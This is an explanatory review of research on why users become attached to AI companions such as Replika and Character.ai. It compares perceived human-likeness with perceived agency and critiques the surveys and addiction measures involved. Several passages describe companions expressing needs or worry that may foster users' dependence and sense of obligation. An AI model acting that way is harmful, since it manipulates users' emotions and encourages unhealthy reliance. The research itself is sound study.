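# Perceived human-likeness and agency in AI companions, and how they relate to attachment, salience, tolerance and withdrawal

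## What researchers mean by human-likeness, agency, attachment and withdrawal

AI companions are conversational systems that people use for company, friendship, romance or emotional support. Some products, such as Replika and Character.ai, are made for this purpose, but people also find company in general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. The systems reply to text or speech in fluent, usually friendly language, and after weeks or months some users feel close to them. These users look forward to talking, turn to the system when something has gone wrong, and are upset when they lose access. Others use the same product and feel little of this.

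Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction have studied whether the way users perceive a chatbot partly explains why some become attached to it and others don't. The same chatbot can seem like a clever text generator to one person and like something that listens, remembers and perhaps feels to another. Lee and Hahn (2024), in *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*, had 137 Korean adults discuss a stressful event with a scripted chatbot called Allen and then rate, from 1 to 7, how far Allen could think and feel. The average rating was 2.9 and the standard deviation, the typical distance of a rating from the average, was 1.3, so ratings of 2 and 4 were both ordinary even though everyone had talked to much the same script. If such differences go together with attachment, perception may explain why people respond so differently, but it may also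 just accompany attachment or result from it.

The number of people who use AI for companionship is uncertain. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article that ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, but the ranking doesn't give a number of users. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analysed posts from seven Reddit communities on AI companions and chatbots, which have about 3 million members in total. This suggests wide interest, but one person can join several communities, and many users join none. Users include adults of a wide range of ages. Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 adults in the United States who used Replika or Character.ai; their average age was 35, the oldest was 76, and 52% were women. Because the researchers recruited only adults, through a paid survey platform,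 the sample is better evidence of the range of users than of the typical user.

### How users perceive a companion

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, intentions or feelings to something that is not human. One of the most common measures of it is the Godspeed questionnaire. *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety* (Bartneck, Croft and Kulic, 2009) presents the questionnaire for people who build robots. Respondents rate a robot from 1 to 5 between two opposed words. The anthropomorphism scale has five pairs: fake/natural, machinelike/humanlike, unconscious/conscious, artificial/lifelike, and moving rigidly/moving elegantly.

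The same questionnaire has a scale for perceived animacy, the impression that something is alive, with pairs such as dead/alive, inert/interactive and apathetic/responsive. Bartneck and colleagues took the idea from the psychologist Jean Piaget, who observed that children first regard everything that moves as alive, and later only what moves on its own. Another scale measures perceived intelligence, the impression that something is competent and can achieve goals. Its pairs include incompetent/competent and foolish/sensible. The remaining scales measure likeability and perceived safety, and the questionnaire has 24 pairs in total.

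The questionnaire has some problems when used to study chatbots. A text chatbot has no body, so "moving elegantly" hardly applies to it. Any chatbot that answers promptly is "interactive" and "responsive", even if it doesn't seem at all alive to the user, and this may inflate animacy scores. The pair artificial/lifelike appears in both the anthropomorphism and the animacy scale, which will make the two scores correlate to some extent. Bartneck and colleagues noted this overlap and recommended that anyone who uses both scales check how closely they correlate. They also warned that the scores serve only to compare one robot, or one group of users, with another, so a 4 does not mean that a robot is "80% human".

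The 2009 paper reports good internal consistency for the scales, meaning that a person's answers to the items of one scale tend to rise and fall together. On the usual index, where 0.7 is the customary minimum, anthropomorphism scored between 0.86 and 0.93 in several tests, while animacy only just passed at 0.702. Consistency is a weak test, though, because consistent items can still measure the wrong thing. The HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of instruments for human-robot research, records no analysis of whether the 24 pairs sort into five groups and no test of validity.

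Personification is narrower than anthropomorphism and means treating a particular chatbot as an individual with its own personality and motives. A user can think of chatbots in general as machines and still regard one of them as sarcastic, loyal or easily bored. Hwang and colleagues measured personification with items from a 2023 study of chatbot users by Xie, Pentina and Hancock.

Two more perceptions, agency and experience, come from research on what people count as having a mind. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 completed online surveys in which respondents compared every possible pair of 13 characters. The characters included a baby, a dog, a frog, a man in a persistent vegetative state, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey covered one capacity or judgment, such as which character was more able to feel pain. The researchers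 looked for capacities whose ratings rose and fell together across the characters, and found two groups. Perceived experience, the impression that something can feel, consisted of hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. Perceived agency, the impression that something can think and act, consisted of self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

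The experience factor accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings and agency for only 8%, but respondents' moral judgments suggest that agency also matters. How much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with its agency and at 0.22 with its experience, whereas reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. God scored high on agency and low on experience. Other researchers have since proposed one, three or five dimensions instead of two.

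Researchers who study companions have turned these comparisons into statements that users rate for their own chatbot. Lee and Hahn used "I felt that Allen was able to think by itself" for agency and "I felt that Allen had the capacity to feel pain" for experience, which separates the two clearly. Hwang and colleagues' examples are less clear-cut. One is that the companion "can convey thoughts or feelings to others", which is the 2007 definition of communication and so counts as agency. Another is that the companion "has experience and is aware of things", which is the definition of consciousness and so counts as experience. Gray and colleagues' *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) lists how strongly each capacity belongs to each factor, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Communication scores nearly as high on experience (0.66) as on agency (0.74), and consciousness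 nearly as high on agency (0.69) as on experience (0.71), whereas hunger scores 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency. A user who agrees that a companion conveys feelings may be thinking of its fluency, or may believe that it has feelings.

The 2007 dimensions describe differences that the average respondent sees between entities such as a frog and a baby. But companion researchers use them to describe differences between users' ratings of a chatbot, and the capacities may not group in the same way in those ratings.

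One person can hold some of these perceptions strongly and others weakly. A hypothetical woman talks most evenings to a companion she has named Theo. She knows that Theo is software, would find it silly to call him natural or humanlike, and is sure that he feels no pain. But he remembers what she told him last week, helps her plan difficult conversations, gives sensible advice and has a distinctive dry humour. The table compares her invented scores with the averages that Hwang and colleagues found among their 303 users, all on a scale from 1 to 7.

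| Perception | Examples of what users rate | Average of 303 users | Imagined user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | incompetent/competent, foolish/sensible | 5.78 | 6 |
| Animacy | dead/alive, inert/interactive | 5.02 | 4 |
| Agency | remembering, planning, communicating | 4.73 | 6 |
| Personification | a personality and motives of its own | 4.63 | 6 |
| Anthropomorphism | fake/natural, machinelike/humanlike | 4.35 | 2 |
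| Experience | feeling pain, fear or joy | 3.38 | 1 |

This woman is an unlikely candidate for attachment if human-likeness drives it, but a strong one if agency does. Real users' average ratings differ in the same direction as hers, but by much less. They credited their companions with intelligence far more readily than with feeling. The exact gaps should be interpreted cautiously, because choosing a point between two words is a different task from agreeing with a statement.

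### Attachment

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the tie between small children and their caregivers, and psychologists later extended it to adult couples. In this strict sense, an attachment bond has four features. The person seeks closeness to the other. When distressed, the person turns to the other for comfort, using them as a "safe haven". The other is also a "secure base", whose availability gives the person the confidence to try things. Finally, separation causes distress. For a user of an AI companion, these features might mean opening the app with nothing particular to ask, going to it after a quarrel, facing a job interview more calmly because of it, and missing it during a week without internet access.

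Many surveys use "attachment" more loosely, for a feeling of closeness or reliance. Hwang and colleagues assume that people become attached to a partner they perceive as safe and reliable. They adapted an existing scale for attachment between adults and added items based on interviews with chatbot users. The average score was 4.84 out of 7. They measured relationship intensity separately, with items such as "My AI companion is irreplaceable to me", and the average was only 3.98. The difference suggests that a fair number of users rely on their companion without feeling that it is irreplaceable. Such reliance is quite different from attachment in Bowlby's sense, which is a bond with a particular individual. A finding about "attachment" therefore depends a good deal on which kind the survey measured.

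A related idea is parasocial interaction, a term Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced in 1956 for the one-sided sense of a personal relationship that audiences develop with television and radio performers. Unlike those performers, a chatbot replies to the user, but it still does not take part in the relationship as a person would. Hwang and colleagues measured parasocial interaction with statements about the companion, such as that it makes the user feel comfortable, "as if I am with a friend". They treat it as a step towards attachment, along with engagement, which is how actively the user takes part in the exchange, both mentally and emotionally.

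### Salience, tolerance and withdrawal

The other group of outcomes comes from addiction research. In *The Biopsychosocial Approach to Addiction* (2005), the psychologist Mark Griffiths argues that gambling, video games and other activities can be addictive in the same sense as drugs, and that all addictions share six components.

Salience means that the activity becomes the most important thing in a person's life and dominates their thinking, feelings and behaviour. A gambler who is away from the machine, for example, is working out how to get money for it. Mood modification is the "buzz", or the calming or numbing effect, that the person gets from the activity and may come to use to cope. Tolerance means that the person needs increasing amounts of the activity to get the same effect, as when a gambler has to raise the stakes to feel as excited as before. Withdrawal is the unpleasant feelings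 or physical effects, from irritability to headaches and insomnia, that follow when the activity stops or is suddenly reduced. Conflict can arise with other people, with work or other interests, and within the person, who wants to cut down and cannot. Relapse is a return to the old pattern, sometimes at full strength, after a period of abstinence or control.

Griffiths requires all six components before he calls a behaviour an addiction. He questions whether a habit is an addiction if the person can stop without ill effects, or if it conflicts with nothing else in their life. For him, the difference between a healthy enthusiasm and an addiction is whether it adds to life or takes away from it.

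The items now used to measure these components in companion users come from research on social media. In *Development of a Facebook Addiction Scale*, Andreassen, Torsheim and colleagues (2012) wrote 18 items, three for each component, gave them to 423 students and kept the best-performing item for each component. The University of Bergen, where the team developed the scale, suggests that a person who answers "often" or "very often" to at least four of the six items may be addicted to Facebook, which is a lower threshold than Griffiths set.

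Hwang and colleagues adapted items for three of the six components. For salience, users rated whether they found themselves "spending a lot of time thinking about or chatting with" their companion. For tolerance, an example item is "feeling an urge to use my AI companion more and more". For withdrawal, users rated whether they could see themselves "becoming restless or troubled if prohibited from using my AI companion".

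The tolerance item asks about an urge to talk more, but tolerance also requires that the old amount no longer has its old effect. Someone in the first weeks of a friendship also wants to talk more and more. Companion researchers inherited this gap, since the social-media version of the Bergen scale, which *Conceptualising social media addiction* reproduces, also measures tolerance by an urge for more. The adaptation also changed the withdrawal item, from whether users become restless when access is barred from Facebook to whether they can imagine becoming restless without the companion. Such forecasts may be wrong in either direction, and a user who expects to be troubled might be expecting to miss a particular partner. Separation distress of that kind is one of the four marks of attachment and need not be a sign of addiction.

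On average, the 303 users scored 3.85 for salience, 3.80 for tolerance and 3.50 for withdrawal, all a little below the midpoint of 4. Even a user with the highest possible score on all three would meet only three of Griffiths's six conditions for addiction, and the survey did not measure conflict, the condition he uses to identify harm. These measures are borrowed from addiction research, but high scores on them cannot amount to a diagnosis. Some researchers doubt that addiction terms apply to the use of AI companions at all.

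Studies also use the same term for different things. Agarwal and colleagues sorted what Reddit users wrote about their companions into Griffiths's six components but renamed the components, calling tolerance "attachment to chatbot". When they report "strong attachment" in connection with AI romantic partners, they therefore mean escalating use, not a bond in Bowlby's sense or even the feeling of reliance in the survey by Hwang and colleagues.

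### How to read the statistics

Most of the evidence consists of associations between such scores. A standardised coefficient expresses an association in standard deviations, which makes scales with different spreads comparable. Hwang and colleagues report a standardised coefficient of 0.265 for one route from perceived agency to attachment. The standard deviations in their sample were 1.32 points for agency and 1.61 for attachment. If one user rates agency 1.32 points higher than another, the model predicts an attachment score about 0.43 points higher (0.265 × 1.61) by this route, which is a noticeable but modest difference on a seven-point scale.

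The route is an example of mediation, in which one variable is associated with another through one or more variables in between. The proposed chain runs from perceived agency to parasocial interaction, then to engagement, then to attachment. The strength of the whole chain is the product of the coefficients of its links. For example, three links of 0.64, each strong by the standards of psychology, would give 0.26 for the chain.

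Because these perceptions overlap, researchers also use multiple regression, which estimates how well one perception predicts an outcome such as attachment when the others are held constant. For agency, this in effect compares users who find their companions equally humanlike and intelligent but see different amounts of agency in them. A perception can correlate well with attachment by itself but add nothing to the prediction once the others are included.

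Moderation means that the strength or direction of an association depends on a third variable. In Lee and Hahn's experiment, a chatbot named Allen gave some participants practical advice and others sympathy and encouragement. The researchers asked participants directly whether Allen had a mind, and also used a cartoon about a white lie to detect whether they attributed a mind to it without deliberate thought. Among participants who did not attribute a mind to it in this way, sympathy made the chatbot's messages seem less effective, but practical advice did not. The type of support therefore moderated the association between mind perception and how effective the messages seemed.

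None of these calculations can establish what came first when all the answers come from a single survey. A user may become attached to a companion because it seems to have a mind. But people who are already attached may come to see more mind in it, as owners do with pets, and loneliness could lead to both. Researchers base the arrows in a mediation diagram on theory, not the data. Hwang and colleagues checked one alternative by swapping the two middle steps of their chains. About half of the statistically significant paths lost significance, which somewhat favours the original order, but the rest remained significant. The team states that its analysis does not allow strong causal conclusions.

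Surveying the same people repeatedly helps to show whether a change in perception precedes a change in attachment, but loneliness could still cause both. To address this, researchers have to assign people at random to different versions of a chatbot, so that lonely and less lonely users are spread evenly between them. Even then, researchers control only the chatbot, not how people perceive it. Lee and Hahn measured mind perception instead of trying to produce it, because they thought too many things influence it for human-like cues to change it reliably.

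## The view that people attach to AI because it seems human

One explanation of attachment to AI companions is that they resemble people, so users respond to them much as they respond to other people. A companion has a name and a personality, makes jokes and replies with sympathy, and after a while the user feels that someone is there. As in close human relationships, the user then goes to the companion for comfort, comes to rely on it and sometimes can't stop thinking about it.

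The view draws on Computers as Social Actors, a line of research whose central claim is that people apply social rules to machines that give social cues, even when they know the machines are not human. On this view, people can become attached to an AI without being deceived about what it is. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (2026) applies this to warning labels: if users readily attribute a mind to anything that converses fluently, a single notice that "this is AI" may not keep them from becoming attached. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 articles in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* and suggest that anthropomorphism may be a precondition for forming any social bond with a chatbot.

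### From human cues to preoccupation

The proposed mechanism has several steps, which are easier to follow with a hypothetical user. A man who has just moved to a new city installs a companion app. The companion presents human cues: it is called Nora, has a warm voice, teases him about his cooking and, when he hasn't written for two days, sends a message saying it was worried about him.

The cues give him the impression of an individual with feelings, and this step has some experimental support. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, found that a human-like identity and expressions of emotion increased people's empathy for a chatbot. Empathy is a response to another's feelings, so the cues presumably made the chatbot seem more like something with feelings, although people also empathize with characters they know are fictional.

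If Nora seems to have feelings, the man may also feel responsible for her. If he thinks she gets lonely, he may open the app on an evening when he would rather do something else. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which Replika users described their chatbot as a sentient partner with emotional needs and felt an obligation towards it. Diel and colleagues summarise one such study, an analysis of forum posts by Laestadius and colleagues (2024), which lists Replika's human-like appearance and its expressions of intense needs and demands among the features that may encourage dependence.

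Next, he feels understood. When he complains about his new job, Nora replies that it sounds exhausting. He takes this as sympathy because she seems to care, though the same words from a search engine would mean little to him. *Tool or Companion* (2026) cites research in several countries in which attachment to chatbots was strongly associated with perceived emotional support, which is consistent with this step. But the same research also associated attachment with privacy and freedom from judgment, which fit the view less well, since a user may feel safe from judgment because the companion is not a person.

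He then begins to seek comfort from Nora when he is upset. *Human-AI attachment* (2026), a theoretical paper, divides the development of attachment into three stages. The user first expects the AI to meet some need, and human-like design helps to create this expectation. He then judges how the conversations make him feel. Finally, he forms a stable mental picture of the AI. If he sees it as reliably helpful, he can turn to it in distress without weighing the alternatives, as he now does with Nora, who has become what Bowlby called a safe haven. An AI companion is also available at three in the morning and takes little effort to talk to, so he can seek comfort from it far more often than he could from a friend.

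The last step, from frequent comfort to reliance and preoccupation, is the most speculative. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (2026) suggests that a lasting impression of being understood may make a chatbot more salient to vulnerable users and change how responsive they expect other people to be. This describes how such conversations feel to users, not a measured effect.

The mechanism applies only to emotional dependence. A student who can't start an essay without ChatGPT also depends on AI, but doesn't have to see anything human in it. He, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* that academic pressure may lead to this practical kind of dependence, while loneliness and a tendency to interpret AI as human may lead to the emotional kind. Surveys that combine both kinds into a single "dependence" score are therefore a poor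 test of the view.

### The Replika studies

Much of the early evidence came from users of Replika. In *Attachment Theory as a Framework to Understand Relationships with Social Chatbots* (2022), Xie and Pentina interviewed 14 of them and used attachment theory to interpret the interviews. The users treated Replika as a safe haven and a secure base, and as a supplement to the people they were attached to. They bonded with it because they were distressed, lacked company and perceived it as empathetic. Only the last reason concerns how human the chatbot seemed, and the users were presumably distressed or short of company before they got to know it.

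Xie, Pentina and Hancock (2023), in *Friend, mentor, lover*, built a more general model from interviews with active Replika users and tested it in a survey of current users. Users who were lonelier, trusted the chatbot more or personified it more also engaged with it more. Greater engagement was associated with a more developed relationship and potentially with psychological dependence. In this model, regarding Replika as an individual may lead to dependence only indirectly, because the user talks to it more.

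Xie and colleagues treated attachment as a moderator and found that engagement did more to develop the relationship among users who were more attached. The view described here puts attachment near the end of the chain, but in this study it also affects earlier steps.

Pentina, Hancock and Xie (2023), in *Exploring relationship development with social chatbots*, used a similar mix of qualitative and quantitative methods to study Replika users. Zhang and colleagues cite it, among other works, for users' impression that the chatbot is a sentient partner to whom they owe something.

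The main weakness of these studies as evidence for the view is that they sampled existing users. They missed people who found Replika very human but deleted it after a week, perhaps because it was unsettling. If many people did this, the studies would overstate how reliably seeming human leads to attachment. The studies also involved a chatbot much less fluent than current ones. People became attached to it anyway, which suggests that a companion doesn't have to imitate a person very well.

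### Surveys of liking, support and empathy

More recent surveys have tried to measure the steps between seeing an AI as humanlike and the effects of that perception. For *Perceived anthropomorphism of AI and belongingness need*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) gave paper questionnaires to college students in their classrooms in May 2025 and analysed 473 of the responses. Students answered about the AI tool they used most. The researchers proposed that seeing the AI as humanlike leads students to like it, then to feel emotionally supported by it, and that this support affects their need to belong, the desire for acceptance and connection.

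The first two links were strong. Anthropomorphism predicted liking with a standardised coefficient of 0.57, and liking predicted perceived support with a coefficient of 0.60 when anthropomorphism was held constant. Support predicted the need to belong more weakly, at 0.25. Multiplying the three coefficients gives an indirect association of about 0.09. If one student rates the AI one standard deviation (1.17 points) more human than another does, the model predicts a need to belong only about 0.06 points higher by this route, on a seven-point scale. The association by all routes was 0.34, or about 0.22 points.

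These results support the part of the mechanism in which seeing an AI as human-like leads to feeling supported by it. But the students may not have distinguished clearly between liking an AI and feeling supported by it, since the two scores correlated at 0.71. A model that kept all four concepts separate fitted the answers better than models that merged them, but the fit was still poor. Its comparative fit index was 0.84, and researchers usually look for at least 0.90.

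The outcome is a bigger problem, because the need to belong is measured by statements such as "I want others to accept me", which are about people and not AI. A high score means that a student wants connection, not that the AI has provided any. It seems more natural to see this need as a cause of anthropomorphism than as a result. Tian and colleagues draw on the three-factor theory of anthropomorphism, which predicts that people who want social contact will be quicker to see human qualities in things. The researchers accept that their data can't show which came first.

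In *Exploring the effect of attachment on technology addiction to generative AI chatbots*, Huang and Huang (2025) used structural equation modelling, which estimates a network of associations together, to relate the empathy users perceive in a chatbot to attachment, and attachment to addiction. This is the order the view predicts. But perceived empathy is only one part of seeming human, and a user can find a reply sensitive and well judged without thinking that the chatbot felt anything.

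Diel and colleagues point out that researchers have not compared addiction scores of this kind with clinical assessments, and that some of the scales do not distinguish relying on a chatbot for tasks from relying on it for company. An association between attachment and such a score might therefore partly reflect heavy practical use.

### Companion roles and signs of addiction

Agarwal and colleagues used a different kind of evidence, Reddit posts that users wrote unprompted about their companions. They compared the roles that companions play in users' lives, such as friend, coach or romantic partner, with Griffiths' six components of addiction. If people become dependent because a companion seems human, one might expect the most signs of addiction in the relationships that most resemble a close human bond.

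The researchers collected 248,830 posts, 62% of them from the Replika community. They used a language model, Llama 3.3, to extract 8,207 exchanges in which a user expressed a need and the companion responded. For each exchange, the model then completed a comparison, such as "AI is like a friend because it provides companionship". Clustering software grouped similar reasons, and the researchers merged the resulting 18 groups into ten roles. They used a separate prompt to have the model mark which signs of addiction the text suggested.

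Mood modification was the most common sign in all ten roles. The table shows the other main differences Agarwal and colleagues report, using Griffiths's terms instead of theirs.

| Role of the companion | Share of all exchanges | Signs of addiction, as a share of the role's exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 36% | conflict 17% |
| Romantic partner | 31% | mood modification 38%, salience 29%, tolerance 15% |
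| Coach | 13% | conflict 25% |
| Guardian | about 5% | conflict 19% |
| Soulmate | 2% | salience 32% |

The results for salience fit the view, since users seemed most preoccupied with companions they described as soulmates or romantic partners. Conflict fits less well because it was more frequent with coaches and guardians. Users valued these companions for practical help and personal growth, so we might expect users to feel less close to them. Griffiths uses the conflict component to identify harm, so the most intimate roles were not clearly the most harmful.

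The comparison tests this view only indirectly, because almost all the roles are human ones, including coach and guardian, and the researchers did not measure how human each user found the companion. The roles describe what users want from a companion at least as much as what they think it is. A woman may call her chatbot a boyfriend while regarding it as interactive fiction, and a man may believe that his AI coach really cares about him.

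Six annotators with master's degrees in computer science or psychology checked the model's labels on only 40 randomly chosen exchanges, with three annotators judging each one. They agreed with one another fairly well, and the model's labels matched theirs 80% of the time for signs of addiction and 94% of the time for roles. Disagreement on 20% of the addiction labels is high, because the differences between roles are often only a few percentage points. Soulmates account for about 2% of exchanges, so a random sample of 40 would contain fewer than one on average, and the check provides almost no evidence about the accuracy of the labels for this role, which has the highest salience.

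The threshold for a sign of addiction was also low. One user wrote about sending an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and then blushing and being too distracted to work. Agarwal and colleagues give this as an example of both mood modification and salience. But salience means that an activity dominates a person's life, and a single distracted afternoon, which anyone with a new partner might have, falls far short of that. The posts may also be unusually dramatic, since people with strong feelings about a companion are more likely to write about it. The researchers kept only posts with a popularity score above 25 from the large Character.ai community, which probably strengthens this bias.

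### The objection that attachment comes first

The main objection is that nearly all of this evidence comes from self-reports collected at a single point in time, so an AI may seem human to people because they are already attached to it. Of the 36 articles on AI dependence that Diel and colleagues reviewed, 19 were correlational studies, and most of the rest were interviews, analyses of forum posts or surveys of how common problematic use is.

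Attachment could easily come first and make the AI seem human. After three months of nightly conversations, the man in the example has good reasons to think of Nora as someone. It would be embarrassing to be so fond of a text generator, and their shared jokes and memories make her seem like a particular individual. He would rate both human-likeness and attachment highly, even if he had thought of the app as a toy when he installed it. Diel and colleagues note that loneliness can also make people more inclined to anthropomorphise, and that researchers have not yet tested the causal links between loneliness, anthropomorphism and chatbot use.

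Some people may simply give high ratings to everything, and Tian and colleagues checked for this in their student survey. A single factor accounted for 33% of the variation in answers, and a model with only one factor fitted very badly, so a general habit of agreeing is unlikely to explain all of the associations. But this check can't show whether seeing an AI as humanlike causes people to like it or results from liking it.

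Supporters of the view reply that human cues come before the relationship. Nora had a name, a voice and a sense of humour in the first conversation, before there was any attachment to explain them. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that dialogue and human-like cues set off social habits so quickly that users may become attached before considering whether the AI is reliable. Tian and colleagues similarly argue that liking should come before feeling supported in their chain, because liking is an immediate reaction to something friendly, while feeling supported requires the user to interpret the AI's replies as caring.

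People who hold this view can also accept that attachment makes a companion seem more human. If a companion seems slightly human, the user may grow a little fond of it, which makes it seem more human, and so on. On this account, the correlation reflects influence in both directions, but the human cues still started the process.

This reply is convincing about the first steps, where the experiment by Li and colleagues supports it, but it doesn't explain why only some users of the same product become attached. Part of the reason must be differences between the users themselves, such as a wish for company or a readiness to see minds in things. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* (2025) describes a study in which anxiety about relationships predicted problematic use only among people who tended to see AI as human-like. Perhaps the impression that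 an AI is human-like is necessary for some kinds of dependence but not sufficient.

The view also has difficulty explaining why people become attached to things that don't seem human. *Human-AI attachment* describes a 2008 study by Banks and colleagues in which nursing-home residents became attached both to a living dog and to Aibo, a robot dog. They gave the robot a lower social status, but their overall attachment to the two did not differ significantly. Defenders of the view can answer that the residents probably attributed feelings and intentions to Aibo, which counts as anthropomorphism in the broad sense. But attachment would then depend on a companion seeming to have a mind rather than on its resembling a person. A companion could seem to have a mind while resembling a person very little, and Hwang and colleagues measured the two qualities separately in their survey.

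## The view that perceived agency matters more than human-likeness

Hwang and colleagues argue that researchers have relied too heavily on human-likeness to explain why people bond with AI companions. They think it matters more whether the companion seems to be a separate party that thinks, remembers and responds for itself. A chatbot can give this impression without a face, a voice or an invented life story, so people may bond with one that never seems human to them.

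The case for human-likeness relies mainly on social habits and anthropomorphism. Hwang and colleagues give much more weight to individuation, the idea that users distinguish the AI from themselves and treat it as an entity with its own information and perspective.

In a hypothetical case, a woman uses a plain chatbot with no name or picture. On Monday she mentions that she is dreading a call with her landlord. On Thursday the chatbot asks how the call went, and when she admits that she accepted a rent increase, it tells her she gave in too early and suggests writing a letter. She knows it is not a person, but it has kept track of something in her life and taken a position she didn't expect, so she has a reason to come back and report what happens. Her brother prefers a companion with a lifelike face and a flirtatious manner, though it forgets everything he tells it by the next morning. She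 is more likely than he is to become attached if agency drives attachment, and less likely if human-likeness does.

*Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) similarly argues that users can form a lasting relationship with an AI companion without ever mistaking it for a human, because it replies to them, unlike a television presenter, and builds up a history with each user.

### The survey of companion users

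The main evidence for this view is a survey of 303 American users of Replika and Character.ai. Hwang and colleagues recruited 320 people through the survey platform Prolific and paid them $5, plus $15 if they shared their chat history. To check that people used a companion, they examined these histories and asked for a screenshot of the companion's avatar. They excluded 17 people who did not consent, did not finish or could not show that they were users. These checks make the sample more trustworthy than that of an anonymous online poll.

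The researchers arranged 22 scores in four steps. The first step covers how users perceive the companion and has seven scores: anthropomorphism, animacy, intelligence, safety (how calm or agitated the companion seems), personification, experience and agency. The second step covers the sense of a relationship and has four scores. Parasocial interaction is mostly about liking the companion and feeling at ease with it. The score for a sense of mutual awareness includes items such as "the AI knew I was there". The other two scores come from a scale for rapport with robots and measure connection, such as warmth and closeness, and coordination, such as attentiveness and a smooth flow.

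The third step is how users interact with the companion, which includes engagement and five aspects of self-disclosure: how much users reveal, how personal it is, how honest they are, how deliberately they share, and whether they share mostly good or bad things. The researchers took this step from social penetration theory, which holds that relationships deepen as people repeatedly reveal more of themselves to each other. The last step is the five outcomes: attachment, relationship intensity, salience, tolerance and withdrawal.

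Hwang and colleagues then tested every chain that takes one score from each step. They emphasise the chain that runs from agency through parasocial interaction and engagement to each outcome. The table gives its standardised coefficients and their equivalents in points on the seven-point scales. The last column is the predicted difference between two users when one rates agency one standard deviation (1.32 points) higher than the other.

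| Outcome | Coefficient of the chain | Standard deviation of the outcome | Predicted difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.265 | 1.61 | 0.43 |
| Relationship intensity | 0.274 | 1.80 | 0.49 |
| Salience | 0.267 | 1.82 | 0.49 |
| Tolerance | 0.248 | 1.78 | 0.44 |
| Withdrawal | 0.246 | 1.92 | 0.47 |

For salience, the difference is 0.267 × 1.82, or about half a point. The salience score averages three statements, so the user who sees more agency would typically answer one point higher on one or two of them. That difference would hardly distinguish a preoccupied user from a casual one.

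The coefficients for perceived agency are almost the same for all five outcomes. Users who see more agency in their companion seem to respond to it more strongly in every way the survey measured, not only in attachment or only in signs of addiction.

The paper reports a confidence interval beside each standardised coefficient, but the intervals appear to belong to the unstandardised estimates. The interval for salience runs from 0.268 to 0.463, which excludes the reported coefficient of 0.267. When that coefficient is converted into scale points, the model predicts about 0.37 points more salience for each additional point of agency, which is close to the middle of the interval.

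### Does agency stand out from the other perceptions?

These chains do not show that agency matters more than human-likeness, because almost all of them were statistically significant, whichever perception they included. Seven perceptions, four relationship scores, six kinds of interaction and five outcomes give 840 possible chains. Only the 140 that ran through the good or bad content of what users disclosed were not significant. Anthropomorphism formed significant chains to withdrawal, and so did intelligence and even safety.

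The likely reason is that each chain contains only one perception. Users who see a lot of agency in their companion probably also tend to find it lifelike, clever and pleasant, so the estimate for a chain that starts from agency includes the effects of those perceptions too. The researchers checked that no two scores correlated above 0.9, but that limit is very lenient, because scores that correlate at 0.7 can easily act as proxies for one another. The paper tabulates the strength of the chains only for agency and plots unstandardised estimates for the others, which makes it hard to compare them fairly.

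Hwang and colleagues also tested whether the two middle steps are necessary, but this test is weaker than it looks. The comparative fit index fell by 0.44 on average when they removed the relationship step and by 0.19 when they removed the interaction step, and a fall of 0.01 already counts as meaningful. To remove a step, however, their code keeps its score in the model and sets the score's links to zero. This assumes, for example, that parasocial interaction is unrelated to both perception and engagement. Such a model will fit badly whenever the scores correlate, whether or not one of them lies between the others.

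The code also leaves out a direct link from parasocial interaction to the outcomes. One of the parasocial items is "I miss seeing the AI companion", and someone who agrees with it will probably also expect to feel bad without the companion, however actively they take part in the conversations. Without a direct link, this overlap can appear in the model as an effect of engagement, which may make the chains look stronger than they are.

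The better evidence for the view is a multiple regression that predicts the relationship scores from all seven perceptions together. The coefficients appear to be in scale points, so 0.27 means that one more point of agency predicts 0.27 more points of parasocial interaction. In the table, "n.s." means "not statistically significant".

| Perception | Parasocial interaction | Mutual awareness | Connection | Coordination |
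|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Animacy | 0.16 | n.s. | 0.24 | n.s. |
| Anthropomorphism | 0.15 | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. |
| Personification | 0.13 | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. |
| Intelligence | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. | 0.24 |
| Experience | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. |
| Safety | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. | n.s. |

Agency is the only perception that predicted all four scores, and it had the largest coefficient each time. Anthropomorphism predicted only one. This supports the view, and neither the precision of the scales nor the format of the questions explains the difference. The agency scale had slightly lower internal consistency (0.87) than the anthropomorphism scale (0.91). Users rated both agency and parasocial interaction by responding to statements, while they rated anthropomorphism by choosing a point between two words. A tendency to agree with statements would therefore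 produce a correlation between agency and parasocial interaction. However, users rated experience with the same kind of statements, and it predicted none of the scores.

Still, agency's advantage over anthropomorphism is least certain for parasocial interaction, the score that matters most to the argument. The coefficient is 0.27 for agency and 0.15 for anthropomorphism, each with a standard error of about 0.06, so the difference could well be due to chance. Anthropomorphism ratings also varied more between users than agency ratings did, so the gap shrinks to roughly 0.27 against 0.18 if we compare the two in standard deviations.

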